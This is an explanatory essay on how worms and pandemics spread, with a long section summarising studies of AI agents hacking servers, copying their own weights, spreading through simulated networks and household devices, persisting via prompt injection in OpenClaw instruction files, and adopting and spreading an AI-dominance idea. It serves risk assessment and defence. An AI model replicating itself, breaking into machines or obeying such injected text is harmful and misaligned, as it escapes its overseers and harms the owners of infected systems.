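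Computers can be made diverse even when they run the same product. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, considered how attackers would react to different defenses and concluded that combining a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defense. With automated diversity, each copy of a program is arranged differently, for example by loading its parts at unpredictable places in memory. An exploit that relies on something being at a fixed place then fails on most machines. Microsoft announced such a feature for Windows Vista in 2006, and eWeek reported that Geer felt "total vindication".

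### WannaCry and NotPetya

Both of the major worms of 2017 used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed by 2012 and used for espionage for at least five years. It attacked an old Windows protocol for sharing files and gave the attacker full control of the machine, without a password or any action by the user. Automated diversity did not cover all of Windows, and EternalBlue relied on a part that still kept data at a fixed place in memory. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools and published it on April 14, 2017. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many owners had not installed it.

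WannaCry appeared on May 12. Each copy searched its local network and random internet addresses for machines with the flaw, entered them with EternalBlue, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. The police agency Europol counted victims in about 150 countries.

Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. About seven hours into the attack, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for a small fee and unintentionally stopped most of the damage. Encryption continued on machines that could not reach the address. Nobody knows why the worm's creators included the check. Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before it was finished.

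It is hard to say how far WannaCry would have spread without its kill switch. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, but that count includes repeat infections of the same machines. Halstead and Righetti calculate that with a doubling time of 1.2 hours, the worm would have reached 400 million machines in only 13 more hours. They consider that figure too high, because growth slows as susceptible machines run out and defenders disconnect others. The doubling time is also doubtful, because seven hours of growth at that rate would produce 230,000 infections only if the worm had started on about 4,000 machines.

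NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian state hackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm entered firms through the program. From there it spread with EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could take over patched machines too. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files.

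NotPetya spread only within the networks it had entered and, unlike WannaCry, did not search the internet for new victims. It left Ukraine because some of those networks belonged to international companies, including the shipping company Maersk, which had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian office. It also hit many Russian companies. Microsoft saw infections in about 65 countries.

The usual total of 670,000 infected machines is poorly supported. An anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine from a number of large firms, and Halstead and Righetti scaled this up because Ukraine had about three-quarters of all infections. A Ukrainian official said the worm had wiped 10 percent of the country's computers. This matches the estimate of 500,000 only if Ukraine had about 5 million computers, which seems low for a country of more than 40 million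 people.

Inside organizations, both worms infected nearly as large a share of machines as the monoculture argument predicts. WannaCry infected 90 percent of the systems at Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications company. NotPetya infected 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70 percent at the Ukrainian post office. Machines in one organization tend to have the same software, settings and administrators, and few barriers separate them. Schneier's objection is much stronger for machines in different organizations, and it helps explain why worms that infected most of the computers in some organizations infected only a tiny share of the world's computers.

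### The CrowdStrike failure

The largest recent failure of this kind was caused by a faulty software update rather than a worm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 percent of all Windows machines were affected, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, so the disruption was worldwide.

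That is 37 times as many machines as WannaCry infected and 13 times as many as NotPetya. CrowdStrike's servers delivered the file directly to customers' machines, which had been set up to accept it. The file therefore didn't have to find vulnerable machines or get past their defenses, and it didn't copy itself from one machine to another.

The failure showed how many important computers depend on one supplier, which a count of operating systems would not reveal. It also showed how far an attacker could get by taking over an update system, as the attackers behind NotPetya did on a smaller scale with M.E.Doc. Such an attack could reach more than 8.5 million machines, because that figure covers only those that ran CrowdStrike's software and received the update in those 78 minutes, while Microsoft's own updates go to more than a billion.

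### Who launches large worms

Halstead and Righetti write that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. They rely on the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major cyberattacks, which includes 17 worms. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004. Criminal groups launched the next two, Storm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. The list then has no worms until 2017, when North Korea launched WannaCry and Russia launched NotPetya.

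The evidence about who wrote the early worms is thin. Halstead and Righetti attribute three of the thirteen worms (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser) to individuals with confidence, and five more tentatively. One came from a group of Indian hackers, and nobody knows who wrote the other four. The list includes only worms claimed to have caused at least $800 million in damage, and Johansmeyer himself distrusts those claims. But the decline after 2004 is too steep for these problems to explain.

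Early worms didn't have to be sophisticated. Most arrived by email and spread when people opened an attachment. One study estimated that ILOVEYOU, which overwrote documents on millions of computers in 2000, took two person-weeks to write, and that Sasser, which spread without any action by users, took two person-months. Halstead and Righetti think the later worms WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of work by people with state-level skill.

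Better defenses account for most of the change in between. Email providers began to filter out malicious messages. In response to the worms, Microsoft started releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003 and made updating the default in Windows XP in 2004, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent. Attackers then needed a much better exploit to reach millions of machines.

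Halstead and Righetti call such an exploit an elite exploit. It has four properties:

- It infects a machine without any action by the user.
- It lets the attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's control.
- It works on more than 10 million machines.

Only five of the 17 worms used an elite exploit. Slammer and Code Red, for instance, did not, because although they needed no user action, far fewer than 10 million machines were vulnerable to them. A large worm therefore did not need an elite exploit in 2000, but the claim is that such exploits have since become the main bottleneck.

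The best evidence is what happened when some of these exploits leaked. EternalBlue took NSA analysts nearly a year to develop. After the Shadow Brokers published it, two governments used it in worms within about ten weeks, although no major worm had appeared for more than eight years before that. Comparable exploits sell for millions of dollars, while a program that encrypts or wipes files costs about $1,000. Spyware companies and governments were behind nearly all of the elite exploits, about nine, that investigators found in real attacks between 2020 and 2025. Skilled individuals still play some part, since a team led by a hacker known as Orange Tsai had found the flaws behind one of these exploits in order to get them fixed.

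Two worms are little evidence for a theory, and the same episode also provides evidence against it. EternalBlue was free to download, yet no individual used it to launch anything as harmful as WannaCry. An unknown author released a worm, EternalRocks, that used seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive payload and the author soon withdrew it. Either the rest of the work is harder than it looks, as the serious mistakes made by North Korea's programmers suggest, or the few months before most owners had patched were too short.

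The two governments may also have had elite exploits of their own and preferred to save them for spying. A worm makes the exploit it uses public, so they lost little by using one that had already leaked.

Motives matter as well. Conficker infected about 10 million machines, but its makers never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention from the authorities. Criminals who want money usually do better by attacking chosen companies. Individuals who want attention, or destruction for its own sake, have less reason to hold back. Halstead and Righetti estimate an 85 percent chance that at least one professional hacker working alone would launch a destructive worm in a given year if able to, and about a 0.1 percent chance that such a hacker could develop an elite exploit. The small group of experts and forecasters they surveyed gave similar answers to both questions.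 If those numbers are right, lack of skill is the main thing stopping these hackers, and anything that supplies the skill would remove that protection.

### What AI models could change

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. It produced a working exploit from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

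Mythos also built an exploit that took complete control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any user action. FreeBSD runs on too few machines to meet the fourth condition, and Halstead and Righetti found no published example that met all four. Their danger threshold is an AI model that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. In 2025, the forecasters in their survey expected such a model around 2030, and the experts expected it a year or two later. Halstead and Righetti now call those forecasts conservative. They could not rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already reach the threshold if anyone could download it without safeguards. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to about 150 vetted organizations.

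Such a model would immediately increase the number of people who can launch a large worm. It could also increase the number of hosts a worm can infect. WannaCry exploited a flaw that many owners had already patched, whereas every copy of a program would be vulnerable to a worm that used a newly discovered flaw. An AI worm that picks a different attack for each machine would not need a shared flaw. However, software companies can use the same models to find flaws before they release a program, which should reduce the number of vulnerable hosts as new software replaces old.

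### Shares of machines and people

ILOVEYOU has the highest published figure of any worm on Johansmeyer's list, at 50 million machines. The research company Gartner counted a billion personal computers in 2008, so half a billion is a fair guess for 2000, when ILOVEYOU spread. By that estimate, it reached about a tenth of them.

| Event | Hosts affected | Population | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
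| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | 50 million | roughly 500 million computers | 10% |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | 10 million | roughly 1 billion computers | 1% |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 230,000 | roughly 2 billion computers | 0.01% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 670,000 | roughly 2 billion computers | 0.03% |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 (no infection) | 8.5 million | roughly 2 billion computers | 0.4% |
| COVID-19, to November 2021 | 3.39 billion | 7.7 billion people | 44% |
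| 1918 influenza | 0.9 to 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion people | 50–100% |
| Black Death | unknown | roughly 100 million people (Europe) | 50–100%, if it killed 60% of those infected |

The ILOVEYOU figure comes from press reports, and nobody measured that worm's spread the way researchers measured Code Red's. An older claim, that the Internet Worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet, is even weaker. The programmer Paul Graham, who was present when people came up with it, recalled that they had guessed both the number of machines and the share infected. The pandemic figures are also uncertain, by a factor of about two for 1918, less for COVID-19 and more for the Black Death. The ILOVEYOU share could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

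Halstead and Righetti estimate that a destructive worm would infect 30 to 73 million computers, or 1.5 to 3.6 percent of the world's total, in scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2019. The share is low even when the worm can attack 97 percent of all devices, because Lloyd's assumed that it would enter at most about a fifth of the companies in any sector and infect about 15 percent of the computers in a typical company. Both assumptions may be too optimistic. The worm in the scenarios arrives by email and needs someone to open it, so one that spread without human help might enter more companies. WannaCry and NotPetya also infected far more than 15 percent of the computers at several of their victims.

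To infect as large a share of computers as COVID-19 did of people, a worm would have to infect about 880 million of 2 billion computers. That is more than twice the 400 million machines that were vulnerable to EternalBlue before the patch, according to GovAI's report. If the true number was a billion, it is about 88% of them. A worm that depends on one flaw could infect that many computers only if nearly every Windows machine had the flaw and almost none were protected by a firewall or a patch.

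## How AI agents copy themselves, and what tests have shown

An AI worm can spread without a flaw shared by all its targets, but it needs a language model to choose its attacks. Even a small language model is millions of times larger than Slammer. The worm must either carry the model with it or connect to one running elsewhere, and both options limit which machines it can use.

### What an agent can copy

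An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and stores notes for later. The agent can copy all or part of this to another machine.

When an agent copies its model weights to another computer, the new copy can run without the original machine or any AI company's servers. The host computer needs enough disk space to store the weights, enough memory to run the model and, in practice, a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. A model can run without a GPU, but slowly.

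An agent can also copy just its program, instructions and notes, and keep using a model on another computer. These files are small, so almost any machine with a network connection can hold them. But whoever controls the other computer can cut off every copy that relies on it. A worm can reduce this risk by running the model on infected machines that have GPUs and having the rest send their queries there.

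A text-borne infection copies even less, just an instruction in ordinary language that leads an AI agent to adopt it and pass it to other agents. The agent already has a model, so the infection needs no disk space or GPU of its own. But the infection ends with the conversation unless the agent exchanges messages with other agents and keeps notes that it rereads later.

### Copying weights to other servers

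Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave AI agents direct access to a target and found that 11 of 32 AI systems could set up a running copy of themselves without human help. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. One with 32 billion succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. The agents did not have to break in, though, and the copying involved moving files, starting a program and checking that it responds, which is routine work for a system administrator.

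Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could also break into the machine it copied itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each run used two simulated machines. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a website with a single planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, copy the weights across and start the model. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered questions.

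Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two (6 percent). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent of runs. The improvement came from better copying and setup, since the older model already gained control every time.

Both models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic does not release their weights. Qwen3.5-122B is an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters and a file of about 119 gigabytes. The 81 percent success rate therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one, which then has to continue the spread. When Qwen3.5-122B attacked the same website and tried to copy its own weights, it succeeded in only 19 percent of runs. A newer and smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 33 percent on a single GPU that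 rents for one or two dollars an hour.

All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72 percent of runs, but Qwen3.5-122B in only 7 percent. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing.

An outbreak requires copies to make further copies. Palisade started new runs from machines that earlier agents had set up, with a different flaw to find each time. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of these runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third. At 6 percent, a copy would have to attack about 17 machines on average to produce one new copy, so R0 is above one only if each copy can attack more than that before someone shuts it down. Seventeen machines is not many for a program that can keep trying, provided it can find suitable ones.

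The researchers also set up four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. It copied itself to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept making another at that pace, twenty doublings would take 18 hours, not much longer than at Code Red's published rate. But this was one successful demonstration, and the agent didn't have to search for its targets.

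The targets were also easy. The prompt named the machine to attack, and each website had one simple flaw, no defenses, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". O'Reilly still thought the research valuable, but expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, easy to break into, and equipped with a suitable GPU.

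The rise in success rates over time is harder to dismiss than any single rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute monitors replication skills because self-copying agents could be anything from a nuisance, such as a spam bot that is hard to remove, to a cause of costly cyberattacks. According to Palisade's paper, the institute found that success on its replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Palisade also saw improvement between two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters each. The older model produced no working copies in 25 runs, and its successor produced a working copy in 4 of 31.

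### A worm on a simulated company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a team led from the University of Toronto made the agent find its own targets. The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and simulated smart devices, and planted at least one weakness in each. Some weaknesses were well-known software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were careless settings such as default passwords. A worm like WannaCry could have entered only the machines with the EternalBlue flaw.

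The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, it correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 (70 percent of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper's figure of 73.8 percent for machines controlled is a share of the 31.3 whose weakness the worm had identified. The longest chains of infection had seven generations.

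The worm gained full control in 44 percent of its attempts. In most of the failures, it had chosen a suitable technique but written faulty code. It still got into most machines because different copies kept trying after earlier attempts had failed. The worm could also use flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. When the researchers gave it public descriptions of such flaws on three additional machines, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

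Every machine had a weakness and none had defensive software, so the 62 percent can't be applied to a real company. The researchers acknowledge this and say they were testing whether the worm could work out an attack, not whether it could find rare targets or avoid detection. They also wrote tools for installing copies, because the model kept making mistakes at that step. With these tools, it installed copies on 88 percent of the machines it controlled.

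The team had only 30 GPUs, so in the main runs all the simulated networks used models from a shared pool, and the worm didn't carry its own. Whenever the worm took over one of the five machines that were supposed to have a GPU, the team counted it as new computing power. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm copied and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69 percent. The evidence for each part is good, but the 15 runs don't show how fast the worm would spread if it had to set up its own models as it went.

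Even with the shared pool, growth was slow. The number of running copies rose from one to about 21 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours on average. Slammer took less than 40 seconds to grow as much. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, so the doubling time was not constant. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would become exponential on the internet.

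### Copying onto household devices

A worm that needs a powerful GPU can run its model on only a small share of the world's computers. But Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheaper devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet.

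The researchers tested the hardware and the spreading separately. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the hardware test used 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the chosen model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split it into small pieces and ran one on each box. The model ran, though slowly. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

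To test whether a worm could spread, the researchers set up eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and put the worm on one of them. It had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller open-weight models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. When small models could leave notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

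The researchers say a small model could not yet complete the whole replication process. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, and small replicators to become possible soon after. The improvement between the two Qwen models makes this forecast plausible, but it is still an extrapolation.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread and that the target machines required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps.

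The objection about orders matters little for a worm that somebody releases on purpose, because that person would give it the same orders. It matters more for an agent that starts copying itself unasked. The lack of a login is a serious limitation, because getting in was the step that failed most often in the Toronto experiment. Many household devices are badly secured, but a test without logins cannot show how many a small model could enter.

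The three experiments complement one another, but none combines all the parts. Palisade's agents broke in and carried their own weights, but only onto servers with large GPUs. The Toronto worm found its own targets, but borrowed its computing power. Anthropic ran a model on cheap devices, but only a larger model completed the whole chain of copies.

### File size and hardware

The most common technical objection to the idea that AI could replicate itself is that the files are too large. At 100 megabits per second, a copy of the Slammer worm takes 0.03 milliseconds to send, while a large model takes most of a working day. The times in the table are for one copy sent over one connection at full speed.

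| Program or model | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 26 billion parameters, half a byte each | 13 GB | 17 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| 800 billion parameters, half a byte each | 400 GB | 8 hours 53 minutes |

Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes makes the file a quarter as large, but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. At that size, the 26-billion-parameter model takes 17 minutes to copy, which is less than Code Red's published doubling time of 37 minutes. An AI worm's file size would keep it from spreading as fast as Slammer, but not from spreading around the world in days.

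Servers often have faster connections than the table assumes. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy, including the break-in and setup. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of sending them from the infected machine, although nobody had suggested this. Downloading avoids slow upload speeds, but the worm then depends on a website that can block it.

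Hardware limits the spread of these agents more than copying time does. The Toronto team's worm used a model that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The team writes that the two classes of GPU it used have shipped in the millions over the past four years. Three million GPUs would equal about 0.15 percent of the number of computers in the world, which is roughly 2 billion. The number of machines containing these GPUs is smaller still, because one server often holds several.

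Machines without a GPU can still spread the worm by sending queries to machines that have one. The simulated company had 5 GPU machines and 28 others, so each GPU machine would have served about six others. If a worm in the wider world found only one suitable GPU machine per thousand, that machine would have to serve 999 others, and the copies would spend most of their time waiting for answers. A smaller model would shorten the wait because it could run on more machines.

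Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for household devices. The delay must come mainly from running the model on weak hardware, because a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second can send a 13-gigabyte model in less than an hour and a half.

If one running model occupies 15 TV boxes, it has to take over 15 more before a second one can run. To double the number of boxes every three days, each running model would have to infect about three and a half boxes a day, or one every seven hours. At an assumed one token (a word or part of a word) per second, a model could write about 25,000 tokens in seven hours to find a box, get in and set it up, including all failed attempts. That seems tight for a small model that makes many mistakes. A model that fits on one or two boxes would have much more time per infection.

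If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, the worm would spread about as fast as COVID-19 did in early 2020. It could reach a billion devices in 90 days if that many were susceptible.

### Infections made of text

Text-borne infections avoid the size problem because the agent that receives the text already has a model. A 4,000-character message is only about ten times as long as Slammer. An early example was Morris II, an experimental text that spread between AI email assistants when they forwarded messages containing it.

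*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent infection on OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging apps. More than 40,000 OpenClaw agents were active in April 2026. Each agent keeps its standing instructions in text files, which it rereads whenever it starts. The model cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from other text in these files, so any text that gets into them has the same authority as the owner's instructions.

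The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a closed network, using five AI models and three kinds of harmful payload. The infection arrived through a web page, an add-on package or a direct message. In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts to infect another. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the victim's files, the payload ran after a restart and the victim then passed on the infection.

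The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 84 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks through add-on packages succeeded in 82 percent of trials, compared with 55 percent for direct messages and 51 percent for web pages. With DeepSeek V3.2, the first attempt succeeded 54 percent of the time, and allowing up to two more attempts raised the success rate to 78 percent.

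No agent removed the infection itself. In all 90 trials of a separate set, the text was still in the files after five restarts. The researchers also followed chains of up to five infections. Chains that used add-on packages lasted 4.8 steps on average, because each agent passed on the same package. Chains of direct messages lasted only 3.0 steps, because agents reworded the text and its instructions became vaguer at each step.

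An adapted version worked on Hermes Agent, a similar program from a different developer, in 57 percent of trials, compared with 91 percent on OpenClaw with the same model and route. Hermes loads add-ons only when needed and scans new ones for suspicious commands, which lowered the rate but didn't stop the infection.

### What the projection for 40,000 agents means

Zhang and colleagues then used the SIS model to estimate how far the infection would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that in each cycle of interaction, an infected agent contacts five others and 5 percent of infected agents recover. An infected agent would at first infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle with MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 with Kimi K2.5.

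The paper labels these two numbers "R0", but they are infection rates per cycle, which the standard R0 divides by the recovery rate. An agent with a 5 percent chance of recovery per cycle stays infected for 20 cycles on average and can keep infecting others throughout. The paper gives the standard ratio as well, after converting both numbers to continuous rates. With *k* for contacts per cycle, *p* for the chance that a contact passes on the infection and *γ* for the share of infected agents that recover per cycle, the ratio is:

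R0 = ln(1 + k × p) / (−ln(1 − γ))

The standard ratio is ln(3)/0.051, or about 21, for Kimi K2.5 and about 32 for MiniMax-M2.5. An infection can persist when this ratio is above one, but that threshold doesn't apply to the number the paper labels R0. For example, if each agent contacted only one other per cycle, at the average success rate of 0.63, the paper's R0 would be 0.63, which wrongly suggests that the infection would die out. The standard ratio would be about 9.5, and the infection would level off with about 90 percent of agents infected.

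With five contacts, the projected share of infected agents settles at 95 to 97 percent, depending on the model. If half of all infected agents recovered in each cycle, R0 would be between 1.6 and 2.4, and 37 to 58 percent of agents would be infected in the long run.

These percentages follow mostly from the assumptions. Nobody measured the five contacts per cycle, and the model assumes that agents mix at random. Real agents probably exchange most messages with the same few others, which would slow the infection, as local exchange slowed viruses on floppy disks. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread outside the laboratory, partly because people in the same chat might notice the messages. A cycle has no fixed length in hours, so the projection doesn't show how long the outbreak would take.

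### Ideas that spread between agents

AgentWorm's text is disguised as a setup instruction. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents would also spread an idea that another agent had persuaded them to accept. They had six agents work on a shared programming project and secretly gave one of them an idea to promote. That agent could only send messages. The ideas were a devotion to whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. The researchers had a language model rewrite the promoter's instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread the idea best.

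An agent counted as infected if its memory file contained a clear argument for the idea at the end of the test. The harmless ideas spread more easily than the harmful ones. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents that used Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among those that used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The more capable models tended to resist harmful ideas better, though the models also differed in other ways.

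Infected agents changed what they worked on. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no way to do so. Agents that had adopted the idea of AI dominance often wrote programs to spread it further, but they tried to reach the settings of the system they ran on in only 1 of 20 trials.

Most of this spread came directly from the first infected agent. When that agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea on to the rest, few agents adopted it. This is a serious weakness, because an infection grows exponentially only if newly infected agents also infect others.

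The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages and lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in their files. Each newly infected agent then met others.

Some ideas stayed mostly intact through ten steps, but many changed as agents reworded them. A message about American dominance turned into a reminder that the agents depended on a common kind of processor and operating system. The message spread just as well after losing its original meaning. The versions that stayed intact usually included an instruction to copy part of the text word for word.

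Agents became almost completely immune to mind viruses when their standing instructions included a brief warning about self-propagating ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but limited risk, because they work on only some models, take some effort to create and are fairly easy to defend against.

Warnings worked much less well against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues tested three increasingly detailed versions of security advice that OpenClaw users had published. Without a warning, the attack succeeded in 65 percent of trials across the four models tested. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55 percent, and the most detailed version, which told agents never to change their own files at an outsider's request, lowered it to 37 percent.

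The difference may come from what each infection requires the agent to do. An agent can recognize an attempt to convert it to a cause, especially after a specific warning about it. An add-on package with instructions to change the agent's settings looks like ordinary work, and this route still succeeded half the time against the most detailed warning. AgentWorm also writes itself into the same files as the warning, and agents often followed its specific steps instead of the warning's general rule. The two teams also used mostly different models, so the comparison can't show which explanation matters most.

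Restrictions outside the model were more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the agents from running most commands, the payload never ran, but 70 percent of agents still passed on the infection, down from 76 percent. Running each agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that discards all changes at the end of a session, stopped the infection completely. OpenClaw already includes this option, but it was not turned on in any of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers checked, all of which users had posted publicly.

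An outbreak of this kind can't infect more agents than are connected. The 40,000 OpenClaw agents amount to about half the number of hosts that Slammer infected, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Far more people use AI chatbots, but a chatbot that exchanges messages only with its user can't spread an infection to other agents.

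## Hidden spread, severity and change over time

The number of susceptible hosts an infection reaches depends partly on how soon people notice it. SARS, caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, reached four continents in the first half of 2003 but killed fewer than 800 people before health authorities stopped it. According to *Avian Influenza*, the main reason was that people with SARS were not contagious until they had symptoms, so finding and isolating the sick was enough to stop the spread.

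### Spreading before symptoms

In SARS, symptoms could appear before patients became contagious, so doctors could isolate them before they infected anyone. This may explain why SARS was so much easier to control than COVID-19, according to *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that isolating patients and quarantining their contacts work better against SARS and smallpox than against pandemic influenza, which people can pass on before they feel ill.

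COVID-19 resembles influenza in this respect. Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, modeled an average infection, assuming that symptoms appear after a median of five days, when infectiousness also peaks. They also assumed that 30 percent of infected people never have symptoms and are three-quarters as infectious as the others. On these assumptions, 59 percent of transmission comes from people without symptoms: 35 percent from people who fall ill later and 24 percent from people who never do.

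The 24 percent is probably too high. *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, a review of 130 studies, found that people who never had symptoms infected their contacts only about a third as often as people with symptoms. But a lower figure changes the total share of transmission from people without symptoms very little. When Johansson and colleagues assumed that only 10 percent of infected people never have symptoms, that share was still half, because people who had yet to fall ill accounted for more of it. If half of transmission is hidden, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms start reduces a reproduction number of 2.5 to 1.25, and the outbreak keeps growing.

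Hidden spread also limits a pathogen's death toll, because people who never fall ill don't die. *Intermediate levels of asymptomatic transmission can lead to the highest epidemic fatalities* models a virus similar to COVID-19 that kills 1 percent of people with symptoms and nobody else. If everyone with symptoms isolates completely, only symptom-free people spread the virus, each to three others in this example. The outbreak then dies out if fewer than a third of infections are symptom-free, and nobody dies if all of them are. According to the model's equations, deaths are highest when slightly more than half of infections are symptom-free. This limit does not apply to a worm, which can spread from a machine for weeks without symptoms and then wipe the machine.

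### Payloads that wait

The author of a program can choose how long it stays hidden. CIH, a virus that infected Windows programs, appeared in Taiwan in mid-1998. Its most common version did no visible damage until April 26, 1999, when it overwrote part of the hard disk and, on some computers, the chip needed to start the machine. The date did not depend on when a computer had been infected.

The hackers who broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, used a shorter delay. They hid an implant in updates that the company sent out from March 2020. After installation, the implant did nothing for up to two weeks and then contacted the hackers. Automated security tests usually run a suspicious program for far less time than that. About 18,000 customers installed the implant, and nobody identified it until December. It was built for spying and did not copy itself.

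A pathogen's delay before symptoms has to evolve. *Superinfection and the evolution of an initial asymptomatic stage* (Saad-Roy, Grenfell and colleagues, 2021) treats a symptom-free first stage as an evolving trait. Human behavior can also influence the timing of an infection. *Isolation may select for earlier and higher peak viral load* suggests that isolating patients favors variants of the COVID-19 virus whose viral load peaks sooner.

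Pathogens can evolve very long delays between infection and serious illness. Without treatment, HIV typically takes about ten years to cause AIDS. But the delay starts when each person is infected, so the first people infected usually fall ill first, which warns everyone else. Computers keep accurate clocks, so a worm could disable a billion machines on the same day, which a pathogen can't do to people.

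A delay also gives defenders time to find the program. Antivirus companies could detect CIH months before April 1999, and computers with up-to-date antivirus software were safe. Defenders can sometimes also read the trigger date in the code. Code Red was programmed to start flooding the White House website with traffic on July 20, 2001. Analysts discovered this in time, and the site moved to another address.

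How long a worm must stay hidden depends on how fast it spreads. Thirty doublings take a worm from one machine to about a billion. At Code Red's published doubling time, a worm could reach that many susceptible machines in 18.5 hours. A self-replicating agent whose numbers double every three days would have to stay hidden for 90 days to do the same.

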